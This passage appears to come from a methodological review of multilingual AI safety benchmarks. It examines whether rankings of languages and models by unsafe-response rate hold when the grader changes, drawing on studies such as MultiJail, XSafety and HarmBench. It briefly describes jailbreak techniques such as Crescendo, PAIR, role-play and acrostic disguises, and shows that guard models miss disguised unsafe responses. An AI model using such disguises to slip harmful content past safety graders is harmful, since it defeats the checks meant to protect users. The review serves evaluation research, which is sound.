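| Chinese | 284 | 24 | 6 | 283 | 31 | 1 |
| Italian | 257 | 52 | 6 | 257 | 56 | 2 |
| Vietnamese | 263 | 33 | 19 | 271 | 41 | 3 |
| Arabic | 267 | 32 | 16 | 271 | 38 | 6 |
| Korean | 267 | 34 | 13 | 264 | 49 | 2 |
| Thai | 278 | 32 | 4 | 283 | 32 | 0 |
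| Bengali | 268 | 39 | 8 | 268 | 44 | 3 |
| Swahili | 88 | 129 | 94 | 111 | 133 | 71 |
| Javanese | 163 | 33 | 139 | 178 | 46 | 111 |

Claude labels 61 more responses unsafe than GPT-4o does, or about 1.9% of the total. By language, the difference ranges from one fewer in English to 15 more in Korean. Swahili and Italian remain the two most unsafe languages, and English and Chinese the two safest, but Bengali moves from third most unsafe to fifth, behind Korean and Javanese.

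Ten languages make 45 pairs. Using the unsafe counts, 41 pairs have the same order under both judges and two have opposite orders (Bengali with Korean, and Bengali with Javanese). Two more tie under GPT-4o only (Arabic with Thai, and Vietnamese with Javanese). So

τ_b = (41 − 2) / √[(43 + 2)(43 + 0)] ≈ 0.89.

The four languages at the ends of the ranking account for much of this agreement. Among the six in the middle, tau-b is 0.64. The disagreement among those six may mean little, because five of them have between 32 and 34 unsafe responses under GPT-4o. A count of 33 out of 315 has a standard deviation of about five from the choice of prompts alone, so the five counts are too close to rank reliably.

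Changing how invalid replies are treated has a larger effect than changing the judge. The next table gives the percentage of valid replies that are unsafe.

| Language | GPT-4o | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Chinese | 7.8 | 9.9 |
| Thai | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| Arabic | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| Vietnamese | 11.1 | 13.1 |
| Korean | 11.3 | 15.7 |
| Bengali | 12.7 | 14.1 |
| Italian | 16.8 | 17.9 |
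| Javanese | 16.8 | 20.5 |
| Swahili | 59.4 | 54.5 |

With GPT-4o as the judge, changing whether invalid replies are counted moved Javanese from joint fifth most unsafe to tied second with Italian. Changing the judge moved no language by more than two places. Tau-b between GPT-4o's rankings with and without invalid replies is 0.84, lower than the 0.89 between the two judges' rankings.

Leaving out invalid replies also brings the judges' rankings closer together. Only Bengali and Korean still swap places, and tau-b rises to 0.96. Much of the original disagreement was apparently about what counts as a valid reply, since GPT-4o labels 106 more responses invalid than Claude does.

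The Javanese data contain an error. MultiJail has 315 prompts per language, but each Javanese row adds up to 335. Zhang, Liu and colleagues removed eight GPT-4o grades because of errors, which explains the small shortfalls in other languages but not the excess in Javanese. The paper does not explain the 20 extra responses or show which column contains them.

If all 20 extra responses are in the invalid column, the Javanese figure under GPT-4o stays at 16.8%. If they are in the safe column, it rises to 18.8%, and Javanese is clearly second. If they are in the unsafe column, only 13 unsafe responses remain, the figure drops to 7.4%, and Javanese is second safest whether or not invalid replies count. The last case seems unlikely. Both judges' rows are too large by the same amount, which suggests that 20 responses entered the file twice, and fewer than one in six Javanese responses is unsafe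 under either judge. The size of the Javanese move remains uncertain because only the original file can show where the error is.

It is also unclear which version of the Llama model the judges graded. GPT-4o's counts give an overall unsafe rate of about 13.2%, while the paper's main results give 12.5% for the original model and 13.9% for the retrained one.

### Why totals are not enough for a paired test

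Both judges graded the same responses, so a paired test such as McNemar's is a natural way to test whether their unsafe rates differ. It uses only the responses on which the judges disagree, and checks whether they split evenly between those that only the first judge flagged and those that only the second flagged. Published totals give only the difference between these two counts.

In Korean, GPT-4o flagged 34 responses and Claude flagged 49. With those totals, the number of responses flagged by both could be anywhere from 0 to 34. If Claude flagged all of GPT-4o's 34 and 15 more, the graders' disagreements split 0 to 15, and the exact test gives a p-value of about 0.00006. If the two lists have no response in common, the disagreements split 34 to 49, and the p-value is about 0.12.

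The paper's human check has the same limitation. People labelled 136 of 300 responses unsafe, and GPT-4o labelled 150 unsafe. The paper describes this as a 4.6% grading discrepancy, but that is only the difference between the totals. People and GPT-4o could have disagreed on as few as 14 responses or, in principle, as many as 286.

McNemar's test is also too narrow to test a change in ranking. It can show that Claude is stricter than GPT-4o in Korean, but whether Korean and Bengali swap places depends on whether that difference is larger in Korean than in Bengali. GPT-4o labels five more responses unsafe in Bengali than in Korean, and Claude labels five fewer. Testing this ten-response change requires resampling the prompts, which again needs the label of every response. Readers can run all of these tests if a team publishes one row per response, with a column for each grader.

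### Common mistakes and their signs

Comparing labels side by side makes some mistakes easy to recognise. OpenAI's moderation API scores a response without access to the request. Wan and colleagues found that it flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that were not harmful according to the human labels, and 32 of these contained a standard refusal phrase. Most were refusals to help with bombs or other weapons, so the API probably flagged them because they mentioned weapons.

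Keyword matching errs in the opposite direction, because it counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's responses to the translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Counting such responses as successes explains part of the 96.0% success rate and would make low-resource languages look far more dangerous than they are.

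Other mistakes leave signs in the summary tables.

| Sign in the results | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| The number of graded responses differs between graders | Failed gradings dropped out without a record |
| A language has more labels than prompts | The file contains duplicate responses |
| A grader gives every model nearly the same rate in one language, while other graders separate them | The grader cannot read that language |
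| The unsafe rate is highest where the share of broken text is highest | The grader treats broken text as compliance |
| Two graders drift apart as machine translation gets worse | Only one of them read translations |
| A grader disagrees with its own earlier labels as often as with another grader | Someone regenerated the responses, or the grader's labels are mostly chance |
| Models look safest under graders from their own developers | The graders favour their developers' models |

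## Does the order of languages survive a change of grader?

Wide gaps in unsafe rates between languages have mostly remained when one LLM judge was replaced with another, but gaps of a few percentage points often have not. The evidence is limited because few studies publish unsafe rates by language under more than one grader. The 2026 study that found English the least safe language had two other judges regrade some of its responses, but it reports the resulting unsafe rates only for all ten languages combined.

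### Much stricter judges on XSafety

The largest disagreement between judges is in XSafety, whose main results use ChatGPT as the grader. Claude 3 labelled 85.1% of ChatGPT's responses unsafe and Gemini labelled 44.8% unsafe, while people labelled 7.7% unsafe. Wang and colleagues had tested the two judges to see whether averaging several would improve the labels, and decided that adding them could make the labels worse.

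They give one total per judge and do not name the languages. The 7.7% matches the average over 2,000 responses in eight languages that people had labelled for another check, so the judges probably graded the same sample. If so, neither judge graded any responses in Arabic or in Bengali, where ChatGPT's unsafe rate was highest.

Totals can't show whether the order of languages changed, but they show that Claude 3's order would have meant very little. If 7.7% of responses are truly unsafe, a judge that flags 85.1% must be flagging at least 84% of the safe ones, even if it catches every unsafe one. Because it flags safe responses almost as often as unsafe ones, every gap between languages shrinks to at most 16% of its true size. People found 2.3% of the English responses unsafe and 10.6% of the Japanese ones. Claude 3 would shrink that 8.3-point gap to at most about 1.3 points, even if it were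 equally strict in both languages. With 250 responses per language, a rate near 85% has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so chance could easily reverse their order. For Gemini, the same arithmetic leaves a gap of at most five points.

GPT-4 was also stricter than ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues had it regrade responses in English, Chinese and Hindi, and people then labelled 100 random cases in which the two judges disagreed. ChatGPT was right in 76 of them. In 70 of those 76, GPT-4 had labelled a safe response unsafe. Wang and colleagues don't split these results by language either.

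Claude 3 is now more than two years old, and newer judges give much closer results. In the 2026 study of 61 model configurations, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came within four points of GPT-5.2 on three models' responses.

### The same grader checked on two models

XSafety gives results by language for its human labels but not for its alternative judges. The table shows the percentage of responses that the ChatGPT grader labelled unsafe and the percentage that people labelled unsafe.

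| Language | ChatGPT's responses: automatic | human | LLaMA-2's responses: automatic | human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0 | 2.3 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| Chinese | 7.0 | 5.8 | 38.6 | 40.3 |
| Spanish | 8.0 | 9.5 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| German | 9.6 | 9.0 | 18.3 | 20.6 |
| French | 10.0 | 6.6 | 24.0 | 25.3 |
| Japanese | 12.0 | 10.6 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| Russian | 12.6 | 8.7 | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| Hindi | 13.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 | 40.7 |

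For LLaMA-2, the two orders of languages are almost identical, with a tau-b of 0.91. Only Chinese and Hindi swap places, and Spanish and Russian tie under the human labels. For ChatGPT, tau is only 0.43, and eight of the 28 pairs of languages change order.

The automatic grader was about equally accurate on both models (89.3% for ChatGPT and 88.2% for LLaMA-2), so overall accuracy does not explain the difference. LLaMA-2's harm rates vary much more between languages. The grader's errors were also more even on LLaMA-2's responses, where people found 1.0 to 3.0 points more harm than the grader did in every language. On ChatGPT's responses, the human rate ranged from 4.3 points below the automatic rate (Hindi) to 1.5 points above it (Spanish).

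Under both graders, English was the safest language for both models, and Chinese was second safest for ChatGPT but one of the two least safe for LLaMA-2.

As in XSafety's other human check, the team chose the annotators for their English. The published figures also contain an error. In English, the grader labelled 2.0% of ChatGPT's responses unsafe and people labelled 2.3% unsafe, so the grader and the people can have disagreed on at most 4.3% of responses. But the reported accuracy of 94.8% implies that they disagreed on 5.2%.

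### A judge against speakers of ten languages

In a joint project of AI safety institutes and other government-backed bodies, annotators who knew the languages marked each response from Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B as acceptable if it was relevant and avoided enabling harm, and as unacceptable otherwise. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how often an unnamed LLM judge disagreed with these annotators.

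The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili they disagreed on 5% or less. The judge was not consistently worse in languages with less training text, since it agreed with the annotators more often in Swahili than in Japanese. The low Cantonese figure is not comparable with the others, because the Cantonese test left out jailbreak prompts, which caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages.

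By the human labels, every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English. A disagreement of 18.9% could move Japanese across that whole range if most of the judge's errors went one way. The most common error, accepting responses that open with a warning and then give harmful help, suggests that they did. For example, one user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, and the model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the sample needed. The judge accepted the answer as factual and suitably cautious, while the annotator rejected it for encouraging the test. But the overall results do not break down the errors by direction for each language, so the order of languages under the judge remains unknown.

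English looked unusually bad on privacy in the human labels. Its share of acceptable responses was about eight percentage points below that of the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other model. Privacy was also the category in which the judge and the annotators disagreed most in English, often over responses that gave a warning and then helped. A study that used only the judge would probably have made English look safer on privacy than the annotators found it.

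The human labels have weaknesses too. Each institute labelled one to three languages, and most had few annotators, so a strict team could make its languages look less safe. But the annotators also compared English responses with those in other languages, and they attributed more than 80% of the mismatches to real differences in content.

Local law also affected the labels. The team that annotated the Cantonese responses judged them in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on T.S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" has expired. A prompt that used the poem to test for copyright violations therefore no longer described a violation. In a country with a longer copyright term, the same response could be unacceptable.

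### Two judges from the same company

The order was more stable between two OpenAI judges, although the test measured helpfulness rather than safety. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared open models with copies whose refusal behaviour had been removed. Both versions answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and a judge chose the more helpful answer. If the original model wins less often in one language than in another, its safety training has reduced helpfulness more in the first.

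GPT-5-mini was the main judge, and GPT-5.2 regraded 450 of its comparisons per language from three models. The table shows how often the original model won, with partial credit for ties and narrow wins.

| Language | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| Chinese | 64.2% | 64.7% |
| Thai | 58.8% | 60.8% |
| Korean | 55.7% | 58.2% |

The two judges differ by at most 2.5 points and put the four languages in the same order. This is weak evidence that the order would hold with other judges. Both models come from one company and may make similar errors, and two unrelated orders of four languages would match by chance one time in 24. The gap between Thai and Korean is only about three points, which is small for 450 comparisons.

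A second check did change the order. Yoon and colleagues translated the responses into English and had GPT-5-mini judge them again, using 900 comparisons per language. The original model's win rate rose from 56.0% to 57.1% in Korean and fell from 57.2% to 55.6% in Thai, so the two languages swapped places, while Chinese stayed ahead of both. They treat the small average change as evidence that the result does not depend on the language of judging. That is reasonable for the size of the gap between English and the other languages, but not for the order of Thai and Korean.

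One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese also judged about 100 pairs of answers. Their agreement with GPT-5-mini was similar in all three languages (kappa 0.63 to 0.66). No one made the same check in Thai.

The paper also claims that most non-English languages get weaker protection from safety training. That claim depends on MultiJail unsafe rates from a different judge, GPT-4.1, and the cross-judge test does not cover those rates. Some of the differences between languages are small. For Gemma 3 27B, the original model's unsafe rate was 78 points lower than the stripped version's in English and between 76 and 79 points lower in the other five languages. A difference of two points is about six responses out of 315, so another judge could easily change which languages appear to get less protection than English.

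### Is English really the least safe language?

Zhang and colleagues ran every MultiJail prompt ten times on each of 61 model configurations. With GPT-5.2 as the grader, English was the least safe language for 22 of them: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

Grok's unsafe rate was much higher in English (22.0%) than in Javanese (15.4%), Swahili (14.7%) or Bengali (12.3%). If the true rates were all equal, and GPT-5.2 caught all the harm in English and raised no false alarms, it would have to miss about 30% of the harm in Javanese and 44% in Bengali. Some guard models do miss that much, so it is worth checking whether GPT-5.2 does too.

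Grok might also have looked safer in those languages because it did not understand the questions. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to look for responses showing that Grok had not understood the prompt's language. Excluding those responses and blocked requests raised the Javanese rate to 16.1%, still well below the English rate of 22.3%.

The human check described earlier, with 30 responses per language, is too small to rule out that the judge misses harm in some languages. The two people who did it also co-wrote the paper, and they disagreed on where the judge was weak. The first person's kappa with the judge was lowest in Chinese, Javanese and Bengali, but the second person's was between 0.84 and 0.90 in those languages and lowest in Thai, at 0.71. In English, their kappas were 0.92 and 1.00. The paper also gives the second person's overall kappa as 0.83 in one table and 0.93 in another.

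The most direct test of the choice of judge used 9,450 responses from three configurations, each given MultiJail's 315 prompts in ten languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet regraded the responses, and Fleiss' kappa among these two judges and GPT-5.2 was 0.75. The table shows the unsafe rates with all languages pooled. GPT-5.2 has a slightly different rate in each of the two comparisons, perhaps because different responses dropped out.

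| Configuration | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 28.1% | 27.0% | 28.8% | 32.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.5% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

Pooled rates can't show whether English was still the least safe language under Gemini or Claude. For this Grok configuration, it probably was. Under GPT-5.2, its unsafe rate was 38.5% in English, which implies an average of about 27% in the other nine languages. That gap of more than 11 points is large compared with the changes in the table, although Claude could have added more unsafe labels in some languages than in others.

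DeepSeek's result is much less secure. At an unsafe rate near 3%, about nine of the 315 responses per language are unsafe. Claude's stricter labels add about two per language on average, and a few more in one language than in another could change which language ranks worst.

Zhang and colleagues report agreement between the judges by language. Fleiss' kappa was highest in Korean (0.80) and lowest in Javanese (0.66), with English at 0.78. The judges disagreed on the safety of 16.0% of Javanese responses and 9.5% of English ones. A change of judge is most likely to matter in Javanese, one of the two languages in which GPT models often did worst. But these figures don't show which judge was stricter in each language, as unsafe rates by judge and language would. The three judges have already labelled about 945 responses per language, so a table of those rates would need no new grading.

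The judges also disagreed more on the prompts that separated languages most. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to find prompts that were unusually hard or easy to refuse in a particular language, after accounting for the general effects of the prompt and the language. The judges disagreed on 17.7% of responses for the 100 prompt-language combinations with the largest such effects, compared with 9.8% for the rest. Across all the data, the link between these effects and disagreement was weak (a Spearman correlation of 0.10), so disagreement between judges explains little of the overall pattern.

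Two other checks support the English result but don't test the grader. On prompts from XSafety, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. Zhang and colleagues also refitted their statistical model nine times, each time replacing English with a different reference language, and English remained the least safe for 19 to 22 of the 61 configurations. If GPT-5.2 misses more harm in Bengali than in English, it could do so on both sets of prompts, and refitting the statistical model would not correct its labels.

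### Swapping different kinds of grader

Most of these tests replace one LLM judge with another. Replacing an LLM judge with a guard model can change the order of languages much more. In the comparison of Gemma Guard and Qwen Guard described earlier, Swahili went from the most unsafe of four languages to the safest.

Toxicity APIs are harder to compare with LLM judges because they cover fewer of the relevant languages. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) contains 425,000 prompts from web text, scored by Perspective API, in all 17 languages that the API supported for this purpose. These include only five of MultiJail's ten languages (English, Chinese, Arabic, Italian and Korean). They exclude Swahili, Javanese and Bengali, the languages that studies most often describe as unsafe. XSafety is a better fit because Bengali is the only one of its ten languages not covered.

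Even within those languages, Perspective uses different models. According to *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, it has one multilingual model for most languages but adds single-language models for German and Portuguese. A difference between German and French scores could therefore come from Perspective's models.

### Which differences have held up

For each pair of graders with published results by language, the next table compares the two orders of languages. Tau is 1 when the orders are the same and 0 when they have no overall agreement.

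| Graders compared | Languages | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, on helpfulness | 4 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT and people, on LLaMA-2's responses | 8 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, on a Llama 3 8B model's responses | 10 | 0.89 |
| ChatGPT and people, on ChatGPT's responses | 8 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5-mini with and without translation, on helpfulness | 3 | 0.33 |
| Gemma Guard and Qwen Guard, on Llama 3.1 8B's responses | 4 | 0.00 |

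The best-supported difference is that older or smaller models are safer in English than in the other languages. English was safest for ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 under both the automatic grader and human graders, and for the Llama 3 8B model under both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. But Grok and DeepSeek were least safe in English with GPT-5.2 as the grader.

Swahili's position depends on the grader. It was by far the most unsafe language for Llama 3 8B under both LLM judges, but switching to Qwen Guard made it the safest of four languages for Llama 3.1 8B. The order of languages in the middle of a ranking is usually unreliable, and a gap of less than about five points is not reliable without regrading.

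No comparison in the table pairs a toxicity API with an LLM judge or checks a guard model's order of languages against native speakers' labels. The human labels for the two guards came from people who read Korean translations. For recent models from the major companies, the most useful missing test would compare unsafe rates in each language as graded by GPT-5.2, a judge from another company and native speakers, especially in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili.

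## Does the order of models survive a change of grader?

Models with very different unsafe rates usually keep their order when the grader changes, while models a few points apart often swap. The most detailed evidence, which is in English, shows how far a new grader can move the rates of the same models. The arithmetic behind a swap is the same in any language, but English results can't show how often swaps happen in Thai or Swahili, where a grader may make more mistakes, and may make them on different models.

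### Twelve prompts for one judge

Xinran Zhang ran the most thorough test. Six models each responded once to each of HarmBench's 400 text requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the responses with 12 different prompts. Every prompt defined harm as specific, usable information that enables the requested behaviour. Six prompts told the judge to check the response claim by claim, and six asked for one overall verdict. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert persona, and each of the four combinations had three wordings.

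| Model | Lowest unsafe rate | Highest unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Small changes in the wording of the judge's prompt had large effects on unsafe rates. One prompt had the judge "evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition", while another had it "decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". Switching from the first to the second raised DeepSeek V3's unsafe rate from 21.1% to 35.1% and GLM-5's from 13.8% to 26.6%.

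The order of models changed much less than the rates, because a strict prompt raised the rates of most models together. The mean Kendall's tau between prompts was 0.89. Six models make 15 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means two prompts typically disagreed about one pair or none. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under all 12 prompts. MiniMax M2 was the safest under 11 and tied with GPT-4.1 under the other.

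Only two pairs changed order in the published rates, and both include Claude Sonnet. GLM-5 had a higher unsafe rate than Sonnet under nine prompts, a lower rate under two and the same rate under one. Kimi K2.5 had a lower unsafe rate than Sonnet under every prompt but one.

More pairs look unstable when the requests are resampled. Besides GLM-5 and Sonnet, three pairs swapped order between at least two prompts in more than half of the resamples: Kimi and Sonnet (67.9%), GPT-4.1 and Kimi (55.8%), and GPT-4.1 and MiniMax (51.5%). The 51.5% figure contradicts Zhang's claim that MiniMax's place as the safest model is stable, with reversals in at most 1% of resamples. DeepSeek's place as the least safe model is that stable. The paper's summary table counts only three pairs above 50%, but its full list has four.

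Most of the movement came from the 100 copyright requests. Their unsafe rate, averaged over the six models, varied by 39.6 points between prompts, while no other category's rate varied by more than 5.4 points. Weighted by the number of requests, copyright could move the overall rate by 9.9 points, and the other six categories together by at most 2.7. HarmBench uses a text-matching program for these requests, but Zhang's judge had to decide whether a song lyric or book passage was "actionable", which probably left more room for interpretation. A test set without copyright requests might therefore give much steadier rates.

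Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt ranked the models best. The judge, Sonnet, was also one of the graded models. It did not rank itself especially well, but a bias towards its own responses could still affect the two pairs that changed order. The figures for GLM-5, which belongs to the least stable pair, also conflict without explanation. Its unsafe rate varies by 18.6 points in the main results but by 6.4 in the appendix. The appendix figures may come from Zhang's second experiment, which has almost the same mean and largest ranges.

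### Adding two more judge models

In that second experiment, Zhang divided the 12 prompts among three judge models. Agreement between the rankings fell from a mean tau of 0.89 to 0.74. At 0.74, two rankings put about two in 15 pairs of models in opposite orders. Mean kappa between the judges' labels also fell, from 0.62 to 0.47.

Each judge received different prompts, so part of this fall may come from the prompts. Zhang reports that GLM-5 was the strictest judge, but GLM-5 also received the third wording of every prompt, which had been the strictest wording with Sonnet. Sonnet used all 12 prompts in the main experiment, so for a fairer comparison, the last column of this table averages Sonnet's published rates over the prompts that each judge received.

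| Prompts | Judge in the second experiment | Unsafe rate | Sonnet's rate with the same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, first two wordings | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| Overall verdict, first two wordings | MiniMax M2 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| All third wordings | GLM-5 | 14.2% | 17.0% |

With the same prompts, GLM-5 and MiniMax were both more lenient than Sonnet. GLM-5 had looked strict because of the prompts rather than the model itself. These averages don't show how much of the fall in tau came from the change of judge. Measuring this would require running every judge with every prompt. All three judges were also among the six graded models, so any bias towards their own responses would affect half of the ranking.

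### When a reversal is a measurement problem

A change from a rule-based grader to an LLM judge can have a much larger effect. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) relays an example from an earlier paper on jailbreaks by Andriushchenko and colleagues. With a rule-based grader, the attack succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. Haiku's rate rose by 40 points while Sonnet's fell by 4, which reversed the order of the two models.

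The same earlier paper gives a clearer case of an error that depends on the model. Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely that both the rule-based grader and a GPT-4 judge often labelled harmful. This mistake was rare with other models.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate estimates some underlying quantity, and that two rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are comparable and each rate measures its own quantity accurately. They compare this to a medical trial. A higher survival rate after two years on a new drug than after three years on the old one would not show that the new drug is better.

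Repeated attempts can break the first condition. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful response each time it receives a certain request. A tester who tries once will almost always get a harmless response, while one who tries 392 times has a 98% chance of getting at least one harmful response. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two attacks, which used 392 responses per request for one attack and a single response for the other. A ranking of models would be just as misleading if testers made more attempts on some models than on others.

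A grader can break the second condition even if it is equally accurate on every model. In one of their examples, two models each give harmful responses half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. But the judge is expected to overestimate one model's unsafe rate at 60% and underestimate the other's at 46%. Under the earlier formula r = f + (s − f)p, those numbers imply a detection rate s of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate f of 0.30 for the first model, and 0.76 and 0.16 for the second.

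Using one grader for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair ranking, and it isn't always necessary. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in English and French in Canada, which needs one definition but different procedures for the two languages. A multilingual study could use a different grader in each language, but it would have to show that the graders apply the same definition about equally well.

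*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that judges' errors also differ between models in practice. It compares four judges with human labels on responses from four open models to HarmBench requests, including responses to several kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. The sample was unusually hard, however, because people labelled only the 6,642 responses that another judge had already flagged. They found 1,437 of these harmful. The judges would do better on an ordinary set with many plain refusals, so their accuracy here doesn't apply to a normal safety comparison.

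### Where compliance begins

A newer judge from the same company can be much stricter than an older one. In *MUSE*, a study of multi-turn attacks, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the same grading prompt and the same 190 responses from six models. GPT-4o labelled 23 responses (12.1%) fully compliant, and GPT-5.2 labelled nine (4.7%). In all 14 disagreements, only GPT-4o labelled the response fully compliant. The published figures pool the six models, so they don't show whether the order changed. It would stay the same if the 14 responses were spread evenly across the models, but it could easily change if most came from one or two.

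The main results do show what happens to the models' order when the definition of success changes. GPT-5.2 labelled some responses "partial compliance", meaning they gave incomplete but usable help. This table gives the percentage of 200 requests that succeeded with Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates.

| Model | Full compliance only | Full or partial compliance |
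|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 20 | 67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 28 | 73 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 34 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 84 |

Gemini 3 Flash is the third safest of six models if only full compliance counts as unsafe, but the fifth safest if partial compliance counts too. The other five models keep their order, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.73. Under an attack called Violent Durian, which uses threats of urgency and false authority, all six models rank the same either way.

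Larger gaps can disappear when nearly every attempt succeeds. With PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting its request, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied fully with 93% of requests and Qwen2.5-Omni with 79%. When partial compliance also counts, the rates are 98% and 99%, so the gap shrinks from 14 points to one.

People also find it hard to distinguish full from partial compliance. Two human raters who labelled the same 50 responses had a kappa of only 0.56 on whether a response was fully compliant.

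### Seven guard models on Chinese responses

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of graders in a language other than English. The team wrote 538 risky requests in Chinese and disguised them in 21 ways, such as role-play, split-up text and acrostics, which hide a message in the first characters of successive lines. Four models answered every request, and seven guard models graded the 35,508 responses to the disguised requests.

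Their reference labels give unsafe rates of 11.7% for Qwen3.5, 13.7% for MiniMax M2.5, 24.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 30.1% for Kimi K2.5. They don't publish the models' rates under each guard, so we don't know whether the order changes. They do publish each guard's overall detection rate (s) and false-alarm rate (f), which give a rough idea of what to expect, and the last two columns of the table are calculated from these. The final column assumes that a guard makes the same errors on every model, which would multiply the 18.4-point gap between Kimi and Qwen in the reference labels by s − f.

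| Guard | Unsafe responses caught (s) | Safe responses flagged (f) | All responses flagged | Expected gap, Kimi minus Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 23% | 9.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 60.2% | 14.9% | 24% | 8.3 |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 16% | 7.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 45.4% | 6.8% | 15% | 7.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 15% | 6.4 |
| NemoGuard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 10% | 3.7 |
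| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 7% | 3.7 |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 64% | −4.7 |

Under this assumption, every guard except PolyGuard would still rank Qwen as safer than Kimi, although WildGuard and NemoGuard would shrink the gap to a fifth. The two safest models, Qwen and MiniMax, are only two points apart. WildGuard would reduce that to 0.4 points, which chance could reverse even with almost 9,000 responses per model.

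PolyGuard flags safe responses more often than unsafe ones, so it would put all four models in reverse order. This may be because Yang and colleagues tested it incorrectly. PolyGuard also labels the request, and they may have read that label by mistake. That would explain why it flagged nearly all the safe responses to three of the role-play disguises, which look obviously suspicious, and missed most of the unsafe responses to the acrostics, which look harmless.

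A guard's errors probably differ between the models. All seven guards missed most of the unsafe acrostic responses, which make up about a quarter of unsafe responses. Qwen and MiniMax resisted ordinary role-play attacks fairly well but were vulnerable to acrostics, so the guards may miss a larger share of their unsafe responses and make them look safer than they are. That would widen their apparent gap to Kimi, but its effect on the order of Qwen and MiniMax is unclear.

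The reference labels come partly from LLMs. Three LLMs labelled each response, a fourth reviewed the disagreements, and human experts checked between 20% and 80% of the responses, depending on how much the first three agreed. But the published data include every response, the name of the model that wrote it, and the labels from all seven guards, so anyone can calculate the order of models under each guard without running any models.

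### Model scores in several languages

Most recent multilingual comparisons of models use a single grader. *How I Aligned Your Model* uses GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B for every model and language. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses a small version of Llama Guard 3 to grade one model in six languages, and acknowledges that it has no check on the guard's errors. Its unsafe rate of 24% for one set of Yoruba prompts comes from six responses graded unsafe, which no Yoruba speaker has read.

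*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) comes closer, because an LLM judge and people both graded two models in the joint test described earlier. But the paper measures how often the judge and people disagreed, which can't show whether changing the grader would reverse the order of the two models.

We found no benchmark from 2025 or 2026 that reports unsafe rates by language for three or more models under two graders. The other evidence on model order outside English comes from the smaller comparisons described earlier. The order stayed the same for the two models that people regraded on XSafety and for the three configurations that Zhang and colleagues regraded, but the two models that Shin and Hwang tested swapped places in Telugu.

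### How large a gap is enough

The next table gives the percentage-point difference between two models' unsafe rates under two graders. A negative number means the models swapped places. For Zhang's pairs, the table compares the prompts with the largest and smallest gaps.

| Less safe model first | What changed | First gap | Second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 and ChatGPT, German | ChatGPT to people | 8.7 | 11.6 |
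| DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5 | Judge's prompt | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Judge's prompt | 7.2 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3 Flash, Crescendo | Partial compliance counted | 7 | −4 |
| Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, Telugu | Gemma Guard to Qwen Guard | 2.6 | −9.3 |
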